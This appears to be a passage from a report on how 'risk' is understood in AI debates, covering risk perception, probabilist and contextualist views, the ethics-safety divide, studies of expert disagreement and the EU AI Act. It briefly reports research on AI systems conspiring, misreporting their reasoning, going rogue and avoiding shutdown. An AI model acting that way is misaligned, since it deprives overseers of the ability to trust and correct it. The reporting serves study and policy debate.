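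Many of these characteristics go together. For example, people tend to see hazards that they face by choice as controllable and familiar too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings which rise and fall together, reduces the list to two main factors:

- **Dread** combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest.
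- **The unknown** combines being new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Chemical and DNA technologies score high.

Laypeople's risk ratings follow dread most closely. The more they dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings follow the expected number of deaths a year. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were fairly close to the experts', so errors about deaths don't fully explain the difference. Laypeople apparently also consider things other than deaths when they judge a risk.

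People with scientific training also disagree about risk. Among members of the British Toxicological Society, women were far more likely than men to rate risks to society as moderate or high.

The usual gap between a worried public and calm experts is missing with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) points out that the public has usually ranked the risk of a nuclear disaster much higher than experts do. But college graduates surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, slightly less than the AI experts' 3%. This doesn't show that the two groups mean the same thing by "risk", because they were asked for a probability, and Slovic's laypeople also came close to the experts when asked for numbers.

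### How societies choose their dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that societies must choose which dangers to guard against and which to ignore, because nobody can know about every danger. One of their examples, retold in a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, is a people in Zaire who suffered from fevers, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning.

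Douglas and Wildavsky argued that shared fears hold groups together. The Hima, who herd cattle in Uganda, believed that drinking milk soon after eating vegetables would contaminate the cows. This belief kept them apart from the farmers who lived among them, since people who lived on vegetables could hardly keep cows. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that American environmental groups worked similarly. Members of a voluntary group can leave whenever they like, but they are more likely to stay if they see themselves as a pure minority in a corrupt world that is poisoning the planet.

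The timing gives this some support. Pollution became a popular cause in the United States in about 1965, when it was often less bad than before. But the reviewer objects that some pollution is real. Most pollutants cause discomfort or disease, whereas vegetables in a herder's stomach don't generally make cows sick. He also mentions a 1978 British government report on a gas plant on an island in the Thames. The report estimated the chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at one in 1,000 a year. That is about 5% over 50 years, which is high enough to explain the neighbours' fear without sociology.

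In *Risk Society* (1986), Ulrich Beck gave a different reason why the definition of risk is a social matter. He argued that modern industry produces dangers, such as radiation, that people can't see or smell, so they depend on experts to tell them what threatens them. This gives power to whoever has the authority to define the danger. Like Douglas and Wildavsky, Beck helps to explain why a society pays attention to one danger and neglects another, but someone still has to investigate how large each danger is.

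### Is there such a thing as "real risk"?

Slovic goes further than his experiments require. He accepts that dangers are real but denies that there is any "real risk" or "objective risk", a position he also takes in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999). He thinks people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger and uncertainty. Even an engineer's estimate of the chance of a nuclear accident depends on a model that somebody chose and inputs that somebody judged reasonable.

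Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer if one counts accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous if one counts deaths per worker. To see how both can be true, suppose a mine with 1,000 workers produces a million tons of coal and has two deaths a year. Twenty years later, better machines let 400 workers produce the same amount, and one of them dies each year. Deaths per million tons have halved, from two to one, while deaths per thousand workers have risen from 2 to 2.5. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal may care more about the first figure, and a union leader about the second.

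Even counting deaths involves a value judgement, because it treats the death of a child as equal to that of an 80-year-old. So does counting lost years of life, which gives the child more weight.

The coal example shows that there is no single correct measure of risk, but estimates can still be right or wrong. Once someone has chosen deaths per ton, the number of deaths and the number of tons are matters of fact. Slovic's denial of "real risk" is reasonable if he means that people have to choose a measure, but it goes too far if he means that the state of the mine doesn't affect which estimate is correct.

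### From probabilism to contextualism

Thompson and Dean ask how essential probability is to risk, leaving aside whether risk is real. They place the possible answers on a spectrum. At one end, a pure probabilist thinks that consent, familiarity and control may affect how we feel about a risk but have nothing to do with whether it is one. At the other end, a pure contextualist thinks that no single feature, including probability, makes something a risk, just as some games have opponents and some have time limits, but no single feature makes something a game.

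Thompson and Dean doubt that anybody holds either extreme view, and they place several writers between the two. To see how these writers differ, suppose a city wants an AI system to pick out welfare claims for fraud investigation.

Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple are strong probabilists. They would estimate how often the system accuses honest people and how much harm an accusation does. They would regard residents' other worries as intuitive reactions, which matter politically but aren't knowledge about the risk. They would hope to calm people by publishing the estimates.

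Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, also treats probability as central, but she thinks values affect how experts calculate it. Suppose the system wrongly flags 200 of the city's 10,000 honest claimants, or 2%. If 1,000 of those claimants are disabled and 100 of them are wrongly flagged, the rate is 10% for disabled claimants and about 1% for everyone else. Someone has to decide which rate to report. She therefore wants several assessments, informed by the values of different groups. She considers an evaluation of risk objective only if it can survive criticism from the people affected as well as from scientists, and if it changes when new facts about the probabilities emerge. Thompson and Dean call her a weak probabilist.

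Carl Cranor, a weak contextualist, focuses on how much proof different institutions need. Scientists usually want to be at least 95% sure before they report a discovery, but an American court hearing a claim for damages asks only which side has the better evidence. A claimant who could show a 70% chance that the system had caused her to lose her benefits might win in court, although a scientist would call the link unproven. Cranor thinks each standard suits its own institution, and that a court may deny justice to people who have been harmed if it adopts the scientific standard without thinking.

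Alonzo Plough and Sheldon Krimsky are strong contextualists. They observe that people often talk about risk to express a fear of losing control, whether or not they expect any particular harm. A resident who calls the fraud system "risky" may mean that no official will dare to overrule it, and a lower error rate wouldn't address that concern. Strong contextualists consider insisting on probabilities a political act, because it keeps concerns like hers out of the assessment.

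Thompson and Dean also suggest why probabilism appeals to many experts. An engineer whom the city hires to measure the error rate has to make few value judgements, because the city has already decided that errors are what matter. The engineer can easily mistake this measurement for the whole assessment.

### When probability may be beside the point

Thompson and Dean draw on the law for cases in which other questions come before probability. If someone knowingly and freely accepted a risk, a court may not need to work out how likely the harm was. If someone else forced the risk on them, the probability may also be largely irrelevant. For example, a hospital would wrong patients who had refused to join a trial of an experimental AI system if it secretly let the system set their drug doses, whether the chance of an overdose was 1% or 0.01%.

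A probabilist will answer, as Ana answered Carla, that coercion makes a risk less acceptable but doesn't make it larger. A patient deciding whether to have a blood test would still care about the probability. And if the system had no chance of harming anyone, the hospital would still have ignored its patients' refusal, but it would be odd to say that it had imposed a *risk* on them.

The example is therefore better evidence about which question to ask first than about what risk is. It is still useful to a regulator, who can ask about consent before commissioning an expensive estimate, without first deciding what "risk" means.

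### Why AI ethicists and AI safety researchers clash

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Prominent AI scientists and company leaders signed it, and many specialists in AI ethics were outraged. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, try to explain the outrage.

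Sætra and Danaher describe two loose groups, though they admit that this division is too simple. AI safety researchers worry about extinction and loss of control, and are mostly willing to put every risk on a common, quantitative scale. AI ethicists work on problems such as bias and discrimination, and more often regard the choice of which risk to quantify as political, because it favours some people's concerns over others'. If a safety researcher answers an ethicist's criticism with a probability, this may only make the disagreement worse, since the ethicist was objecting to framing the problem that way.

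One critic, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from "real issues". She suspected that the statement was meant to interfere with the European Union's planned AI Act, and that an elite wanted regulatory institutions that would protect its position. The linguist Emily Bender argued that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. She described them as powerful latecomers who ignore years of work by AI's critics. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, linked the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology with roots in eugenics.

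Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more systematic case in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and not much about politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They think this matters because plausible-seeming scenarios attract political attention. In September 2023, for instance, the president of the European Commission repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament. Their criticism of the papers may be fair. But they also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so a review of journal articles misses many of the arguments that persuaded people.

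These criticisms need different kinds of answer. Whether talk of extinction draws attention and money away from discrimination is a factual question. Sætra and Danaher suspect that the conflict is avoidable, and compare AI to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its whole business may be unsustainable. Suspicions about motives are relevant to how far we should trust a warning and who would gain from a proposed law. But they can't show that the warning is false, since a company may have selfish reasons for talking about a real danger.

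Sætra and Danaher propose placing all the risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. As a rough illustration, they rate extinction as unlikely but enormous in impact, and discrimination as almost certain but smaller in impact. People could then discuss whether to reduce each risk, tolerate it or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would agree to fill in such a grid. The grid also has no place to record who consented, so using it already means accepting the probabilists' view of what an assessment should contain.

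Who defines the risk matters to safety researchers too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His complaint was partly about the odds of disaster and partly about companies risking other people's lives.

### How far the two communities still divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured the division by comparing the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and from the websites of AI laboratories, research groups and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and labelled each paper with up to three risks.

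Almost all the discussion of collecting data without consent, managing workers by algorithm and lacking any way to appeal against automated decisions was in the ethics papers. The safety papers contained almost all the discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, conspire with one another or give a false account of their own reasoning. Consent and appeal are the kind of attribute that contextualists say probabilists overlook, so the two communities seem to disagree about what counts as a risk as well as how likely each risk is.

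Ethics and safety papers both cover misuse, unreliable tests, weak regulation and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, though often for different reasons. For example, an ethics paper may examine whether an explanation helps someone challenge a decision, while a safety paper may examine whether researchers understand the model's inner workings well enough to control it.

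Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to measure how similar the abstracts of safety and ethics papers were in meaning. The two groups have become more alike over the years, mainly because the safety abstracts have come to resemble the ethics ones. Some of this may only be a change in style, since many researchers now write with the same AI tools. The comparison leaves out blog posts, where much of the safety debate takes place, and abstracts are weak evidence of whether the two sides trust each other.

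### A defence of probability

Thompson had attacked probability more directly before he worked with Dean. His *Risk Objectivism and Risk Subjectivism* (1990) questioned the usual two-step procedure, in which experts measure a risk objectively and other people then decide whether it is acceptable. Valverde defended probability in reply in *The Cognitive Status of Risk* (1991).

Thompson proposed that a risk is real when there is good reason to suspect a chain of causes that would lead to something unwanted. He thought any competent adult could understand this. He considered probability a poor substitute, partly because of the usual problems with frequencies and partly because degrees of belief can never be wrong. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% on Monday and, after bad news, at 30% on Tuesday doesn't have to admit that Monday's figure was a mistake.

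Valverde answers that causes usually make their effects more likely, not certain. For instance, a flaw in an AI system's training might make it disobey instructions once in 50 attempts. Thompson also distinguishes between chains of causes that are possible but unlikely and those that are a present danger, which seems to require some idea of probability. Valverde's reply is good, but it overcorrects by defining a real risk as one in which the chain could produce the harm "with high probability". That definition would exclude a 1% chance of a nuclear meltdown, which most people who live near reactors would want to count as a real risk.

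Valverde's answer on degrees of belief is less complete. He says that rational people change their beliefs when they get new evidence, and that there is no exact, true risk to compare Monday's figure with. He therefore agrees with Slovic that there is no "real risk", but still defends probability. He could have added that a forecaster's estimates can be wrong as a group. If half the events she gives a 10% chance happen, her estimates are too low. We can't test estimates of human extinction this way, so Thompson's objection still has force there.

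Valverde wrote his paper at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies financed and where Starr and Whipple also worked. His argument about causes would be just as good if Greenpeace had published it, though an opponent of nuclear power might dismiss the paper because of where he wrote it, much as Bryson distrusted a warning signed by the heads of AI companies.

### How a fear can be mistaken

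Societies seem able to misjudge risks, which would be impossible if a risk were nothing more than what a society judges to be risky. As Shrader-Frechette puts it, "Constructs don't kill people". She recalls that in the 1950s, shoe shops used X-rays to check whether shoes fitted. The radiation was harming customers, but they didn't worry because few people knew it was harmful. The shops stopped using X-rays after scientists had studied the effects.

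She also accuses Douglas and Wildavsky of inconsistency, because they write that nobody can say one way of life is better or worse than another, yet treat environmentalists' fears as especially biased. Thompson and Dean think she misreads Douglas and Wildavsky, since the two never denied facts such as the statistical probability of an accident. They also suspect that many social constructionists overstate their position to draw attention to the importance of social context, without having thought through what that position implies.

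Critics of extinction warnings can't rely on the strongest form of constructionism either. When Bryson calls existential risk a fantasy and discrimination a real issue, she assumes that some fears fit the facts better than others. If none did, her opponents could end the discussion by saying that extinction is a real risk in their community.

On a more moderate view, the social scientists are right that people's values can determine which risk they study, but the facts determine whether their estimate is correct. The city in the earlier example makes a value judgement if it reports that its system wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants but omits the 10% rate for disabled people. Both figures are still accurate, and if the system had wrongly flagged 150 disabled claimants instead of 100, the 10% figure would be wrong whatever anyone's values were.

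Assessors' choices are harder to separate from their estimates when knowledge is as weak as it is about extinction, because a hopeful or fearful outlook may affect the number. It then matters a great deal who the assessors are and how they were chosen.

### What to write down beside the estimate

An assessor can't avoid these choices but can record them, so that readers know what the estimate covers and whose concerns it reflects. Four questions are enough for most purposes:

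1. **Who chose the outcomes?** The record should name the people who decided what to count, say who paid them, and list the harms they considered and left out. The city chose to count false accusations. It didn't count the distress of honest claimants who know that a machine is watching them.
2. **Who would bear the harm?** An average can hide a group that suffers far more than others, as the 2% did. It also helps to say who benefits, since the savings from the fraud system go to the city and the false accusations fall on claimants.
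3. **Who consented?** People consent only if they know about the risk and can refuse it. A claimant who must accept the system or lose her income hasn't freely agreed to anything.
4. **Who had no say?** This includes people whom the assessor could have consulted but didn't, and people nobody can consult, such as those not yet born.

The answers should stay separate from the probability. If the assessor doubled the 2% because claimants hadn't consented, readers would get a false error rate and wouldn't learn about the lack of consent. But the answers may well change what the assessor measures next. If claimants say they worry most that no official will overrule the system, the assessor can find out how many of the system's mistakes officials correct, a factual question the city hadn't thought to ask.

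Some questions about the risk of human extinction are easy to answer. Everyone would bear the harm, including people in countries without an AI company, and hardly anyone has consented to the risk. Someone who puts the probability at 0.01% should give these same answers as someone who puts it at 10%.

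## How to tell a dispute over meaning from a dispute over facts

A record like this shows what an estimate covers, but not why one expert says 0.01% and another says 10%. There is good evidence that the vocabulary is confused, but better evidence that clearing it up would leave most of the disagreement about extinction in place. This counts against the popular explanation that experts are talking past each other and would disagree much less if they noticed.

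### How confused the vocabulary is

The AI Risk Repository is a database of AI risks that other researchers have listed. Its March 2026 version held 1,725 risks from 74 lists and frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, report that people may use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Loss of control" could mean that a company can't correct its chatbot's mistakes, or that an AI system has escaped human authority altogether.

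The review *AI Risk* examines how researchers understand the term across 81 studies. (Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 papers, in a separate review.) To be included, a study had to discuss at least briefly what a risk is. A paper that named ten prominent AI risks without explaining what made them risks didn't qualify, because the reviewers would have had to guess what its authors meant. The included studies cover very different topics. One is about what can go wrong when public bodies in the United Arab Emirates buy AI systems, another is about whether people would let AI screen them for skin cancer, and a third examines the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence.

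Touzet and colleagues note that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability and that in finance it may mean uncertainty about returns, while safety engineers mean the probability and severity of harm. An investor may call shares in an AI company risky partly because the price could double, but a safety engineer wouldn't count a possible gain as risk.

People who warn about AI can use terms as loosely as their critics do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith doesn't define "existential risk" in his report on AI systems that seek power. The 2025 paper proposes using the term mainly for human extinction. That would make estimates easier to compare, but someone whose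 main fear is a permanent dictatorship would have to report a low existential risk.

In *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, Parra-Orlandoni (2026) finds the vocabularies of danger and of risk management inside one company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic damage". Six days later the company announced that outside evaluators would work inside it to test its models. Parra-Orlandoni thinks that people who use these different vocabularies can easily misread each other. They may well, but the two announcements don't conflict, because someone who thinks AI could cause catastrophic damage has a good reason to have it tested.

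All of this shows that experts use words inconsistently, but not that this is why they disagree. An American who gives distances in miles and a German who gives them in kilometres may still disagree about how far away Berlin is, even after converting the units. To find out how much of a disagreement is about meaning, someone has to analyse the arguments experts actually make.

### What podcast guests disagree about

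Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, did this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews that often last two or three hours and have featured well-known people on both sides of the AI debate. They used all but two of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models did most of the work:

1. **Extract the arguments.** Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on people and society, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one.
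2. **Label the premises.** Each premise was a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. Where an argument had a gap, the models supplied the premise that the guest seemed to take for granted.
3. **Look for conflicts.** The models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. If the same person could hold both, the pair didn't count as a disagreement.
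4. **Find the roots.** For the remaining pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction was a "root" if it didn't depend on any of the others.

On existential risk there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. This gave 9,182 pairs, after Koçak and colleagues had removed the few in which one guest was on both sides. They ran the same analysis on jobs and on human relationships:

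| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposed pairs that really conflict** | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| **Root disagreements about:** | | | |
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk were about what will happen or what causes what, and only 4% were about definitions. The guests argued from present and past facts more than from anything else, but they contradicted each other about those facts only half as often as the number of mentions would suggest.

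The relationships column suggests that the method can find disputes over values and meanings where they exist. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected to AI replacing people on dating apps because he prefers real human contact. He could accept Kuyda's figure and still object. But the sample for this debate was small, so its larger share of disputes over definitions and values may be due to chance.

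### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues' main example compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. Their estimates of doom were at opposite ends of the list of famous people's figures.

LeCun argued that superintelligence won't arrive all at once. He said engineers would first build AI about as smart as a cat and would add safeguards at each stage, much as they made jet engines safer over decades of small improvements. If some AI systems go rogue, he said, people can use good ones against them, as people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

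Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. Nobody has achieved this with complex software, and it is harder with an AI system that rewrites its own code. He said there is no second chance with an existential risk. He concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

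The models found seven contradictions between these arguments, three of them roots:

- **A forecast.** Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **A causal question.** Could good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure?
- **A factual question.** Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about failures that allow no second chance?

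The models treated the other four contradictions, including the one about whether safeguards can be reliable, as consequences of the forecast. This is doubtful, because Yampolskiy could come to expect gradual progress and still say that all complex software has bugs.

The two conclusions may not conflict. LeCun talks about managing a risk, while Yampolskiy talks about guaranteeing safety forever. Airlines manage the risk of crashes very well, though nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash. One person could likewise believe that people can manage the risk from AI but can't guarantee safety forever, so the pair would not count as a disagreement by the study's own test.

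Defining the terms clearly doesn't settle the dispute, because Yampolskiy has a reason for his strict standard. If each year brought a 1% chance of a failure that nobody could survive, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%. Managing such a risk for very long therefore requires something close to a guarantee that no failure will happen. Whether LeCun's standard is good enough depends largely on whether people could recover from a failure, which is the causal question on the list.

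### Why 4% is probably too low

The doubt about this pair applies more widely. There are several reasons to think Koçak and colleagues have undercounted disputes about meaning, though they don't conclude this themselves. Most of these reasons come from how the method works.

People who mean different things by a word may not count as disagreeing. Ana, who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, might conclude that the risk is low, while Carla concludes that it is high because companies are imposing AI on everyone without asking. If the models include what each of them means by "risk", the same person could believe both that a catastrophe is unlikely and that nobody consented to the danger. The pair would then count as no disagreement, though Ana and Carla would keep arguing. Of the opposed pairs on existential risk, 18% didn't conflict. Many of these guests were probably discussing different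 subjects, but the published figures don't show how many. Koçak and colleagues read the much higher share of such pairs in the relationships debate as a sign that the two sides were making claims about different things.

Speakers also often leave definitions unstated. Across all topics, about 40% of the definitions in the arguments were implicit, compared with 5% of the forecasts. The models had to infer these definitions, assuming that each speaker was making sense. If two guests say "catastrophe" without explaining it, and the models give both the usual meaning, any difference in what they meant is lost from the data. The podcast may be better than most sources here, because Fridman often asks his guests to clarify their terms.

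Disputes between *conceptions* of risk are even harder to count, since the method has no category for them. Koçak and colleagues classified two such disagreements as disputes about values: one between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom over whether it is valid to assign probabilities at all, and another over whether risk estimates justify action. Similar issues divide Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasters, and few people would describe that debate as one about values. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

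Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described AI systems as future members of a team, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari described machines built to win people's intimacy as psychological weapons of mass destruction. The models classified this as a factual disagreement, but it's hard to think of an observation that would settle it.

The results also contain some error. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but for the later sorting of disagreements, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed with one another. When both models found the same conflict about existential risk, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. An error rate of a few percentage points could easily halve or double a category as small as 4%.

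If all the pairs that didn't conflict were really cases of people talking past each other, a rough calculation puts disputes about meaning at about 21% of the total (the 18%, plus 4% of the remaining 82%). If every dispute about values were also really about conceptions, the share would rise to about 30%. This isn't a strict upper limit, because some disputes about conceptions may be hidden among those about causes and forecasts. But even with this generous allowance, about 70% of the disagreement is still about facts, forecasts and causes.

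### What happens when opponents have time to explain themselves

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the same question by bringing together small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk for months of structured discussion. The results appeared in 2025. In this kind of exercise, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Koçak and colleagues report that the experts' views converged little and that the disagreement, as in their own study, seemed to come more from people's forecasts and beliefs about causes than from their moral values.

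This supports the podcast study where it is weakest, because participants who argue for months can ask each other what they meant, which a language model can't ask a podcast guest. If the disagreement had been mainly verbal, it should have shrunk a great deal once everybody had explained their terms. The institute's 2022 tournament also suggests that the disagreement isn't mainly verbal, since its AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on the same question about extinction.

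Koçak and colleagues mention that the participants' different ideas of intelligence and control contributed to the disagreement. So "risk" isn't the only word that needs defining, and in a dispute about superintelligence it may not be the most important one.

These exercises are also better at ruling out some verbal disputes than others. Anyone who joins a forecasting project already accepts that it is worth asking how probable an event is, so Carla would have little reason to take part. The participants' failure to converge shows that people who share a probabilist conception can disagree deeply about the facts, but it can't show how common disputes between conceptions are.

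Stadelmann (2025), in *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, offers another explanation for why the debate persists. He argues that people's views of AI risk depend mainly on their worldviews, meaning what they already assume to be likely or desirable, and less on what the technology can do. This is compatible with the podcast study, which identifies where two arguments diverge but not why each person believes their side. A person's worldview might explain why they expect AI to improve slowly, but that expectation is still a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

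### Arguments that one side has never heard

Sometimes two experts disagree because one of them doesn't know an argument, not because they use a word differently or weigh the argument differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit this result.) A third were equally unfamiliar with "the AI alignment problem", a much more common term for the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

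Field found that the experts who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. He describes one group that sees AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and another that sees advanced AI as an agent that may resist control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 1.3, and academics gave it 2.9.

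Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but the survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

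The survey also shows that compatible statements can sound opposed. In the first round of questions, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that people overstate it, though a journalist could quote that person on either side of the debate.

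### A procedure for sorting out a disagreement

The procedure proposed below combines Thompson and Dean's distinction between definitions and conceptions with Koçak and colleagues' search for root disagreements. Nobody has tested it on real disputes. It needs two people who disagree and someone to ask the questions.

1. **Write out both claims in full.** Each person turns their claim into a sentence that answers the six questions to ask of any risk figure (what event, how severe, by when and so on).
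2. **Swap questions.** Each person gives an estimate for the other's sentence. They should write it down before they see the other's answer, because people tend to move towards a number they have just heard.
3. **Agree on one sentence and compare.** If both now give about the same answer, they were talking past each other. If one of them refuses to answer because the sentence leaves out what makes the situation risky, they probably have different conceptions of risk, and a number from that person would only hide this.
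4. **Ask each person for the other's argument.** Someone who can't give it may never have heard it.
5. **Look for the root.** List the points on which they still differ and ask about each: "If you agreed on this one, would you still disagree about the others?"
6. **Sort what remains.** A disagreement about a present fact is the simplest kind, since someone can look it up or measure it. The others need different treatment:

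| Kind of disagreement | How to recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | They expect different developments, such as faster or slower AI progress | Agreeing on early signs and watching for them |
| Causal | They expect the same development but different effects | Research and experiments |
| Value | They expect the same effects but disagree about how bad these are, or what would justify them | Negotiation or a vote |
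| Conception | They agree about all of this, but not about whether it describes the risk | Reporting each person's concerns separately |

Forecasts and causal claims are easy to confuse. "AI will be able to design viruses by 2035" is a forecast, and "AI that can design viruses will make pandemics more common" is a causal claim. The difference matters because people can sometimes test a causal claim now but often have to wait to check a forecast.

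### One exchange, step by step

Suppose Hugo and Ines are advising a parliamentary committee. Hugo says the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and Ines says it is 1%. The committee asks both of them to write out what they mean.

Hugo means a 20% chance that people using AI will cause at least $100 billion in damage by 2040 if parliament passes no new laws. Ines means a 1% chance that people using AI will kill at least a million others by 2035, given the laws she expects parliament to pass. When each estimates the other's event, Ines gives Hugo's a 16% chance and Hugo gives hers 2.5%, so they disagree much less than their original figures suggested.

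They settle on one sentence: "People using AI will kill at least a million others by 2040 if parliament passes no new laws." Hugo now says 6% and Ines says 2%. The gap has shrunk from a factor of 20 to a factor of three, so most of it came from a dispute over meaning.

Both can explain the other's argument, and both think that nearly all the danger comes from engineered pandemics. They break their estimates into steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

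| Step | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help design a pandemic virus by 2040 | 60% | 50% |
| Someone tries to use it for that | 50% | 50% |
| The attempt kills at least a million people | 20% | 8% |
| **All three** | **6%** | **2%** |

Ines's total would rise to only 2.4% if she adopted Hugo's forecast of what AI will be able to do, but to 5% if she adopted his number for the last step. Their main disagreement is therefore causal. Hugo thinks an engineered virus would spread before anyone could respond, and Ines thinks AI would speed up vaccine development enough to contain most outbreaks. The committee could commission an exercise to see how quickly a laboratory with the latest AI can develop a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus. The result wouldn't prove either of them right about 2040, but each could say beforehand how much a good or bad result would change their number.

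Suppose the exercise goes badly, and Hugo and Ines agree that the probability of the disaster is 5%. Parliament is considering a law to restrict access to AI that can help design viruses, and both expect it to lower the probability to 2%. If the disaster would kill exactly a million people, the law would prevent 30,000 deaths on average. They also agree that it would cause 40,000 deaths by delaying new medicines. Ines opposes the law because it would cause more deaths than it would prevent. Hugo supports it because he thinks a million deaths in one disaster are worse than a million deaths spread over many years. They disagree about values, so another laboratory exercise won't resolve the dispute.

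Hugo also objects that the risk is high whatever the percentage, because nobody asked the public. Ines offers to write "The public has not consented" beside the 5%. If that satisfies him, he only wanted consent to count in the decision. If he replies that 5% still doesn't measure the risk, he and Ines have different conceptions of risk, and the committee can take consent into account without choosing between those conceptions.

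## What existing AI laws and codes mean by risk

A committee can leave "risk" undefined when it notes that the public hasn't consented, but a law has to specify what a company must prove. Its drafters must therefore either define the term or leave that to companies and courts. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use the language of probability but seldom require a numerical probability.

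### The EU AI Act's definition

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves most others alone. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as "the combination" of the probability of a harm and "the severity of that harm". Faroldi (2024), in *A(G)I and Risk*, traces this wording to a guide for people who write product-safety standards. In that guide, harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment.

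The Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial, and it is hard to say how severe a loss of privacy is. The Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment that nobody could express the effects on fundamental rights in money.

Gasiola and colleagues think severity can still be assessed. A European court has ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad. Judges can still rank harms that can't sensibly be valued in money. A judge who decides that one person's privacy outweighs a company's freedom to do business has ranked those two interests, and many such rulings would add up to a rough scale. But a ranking shows only which of two harms is worse, not by how much, so an assessor can't multiply it by a probability.

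The Commission has not published a method for calculating risk. It still has time to do so before the high-risk duties apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the definition of risk. They also did not delay the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out.

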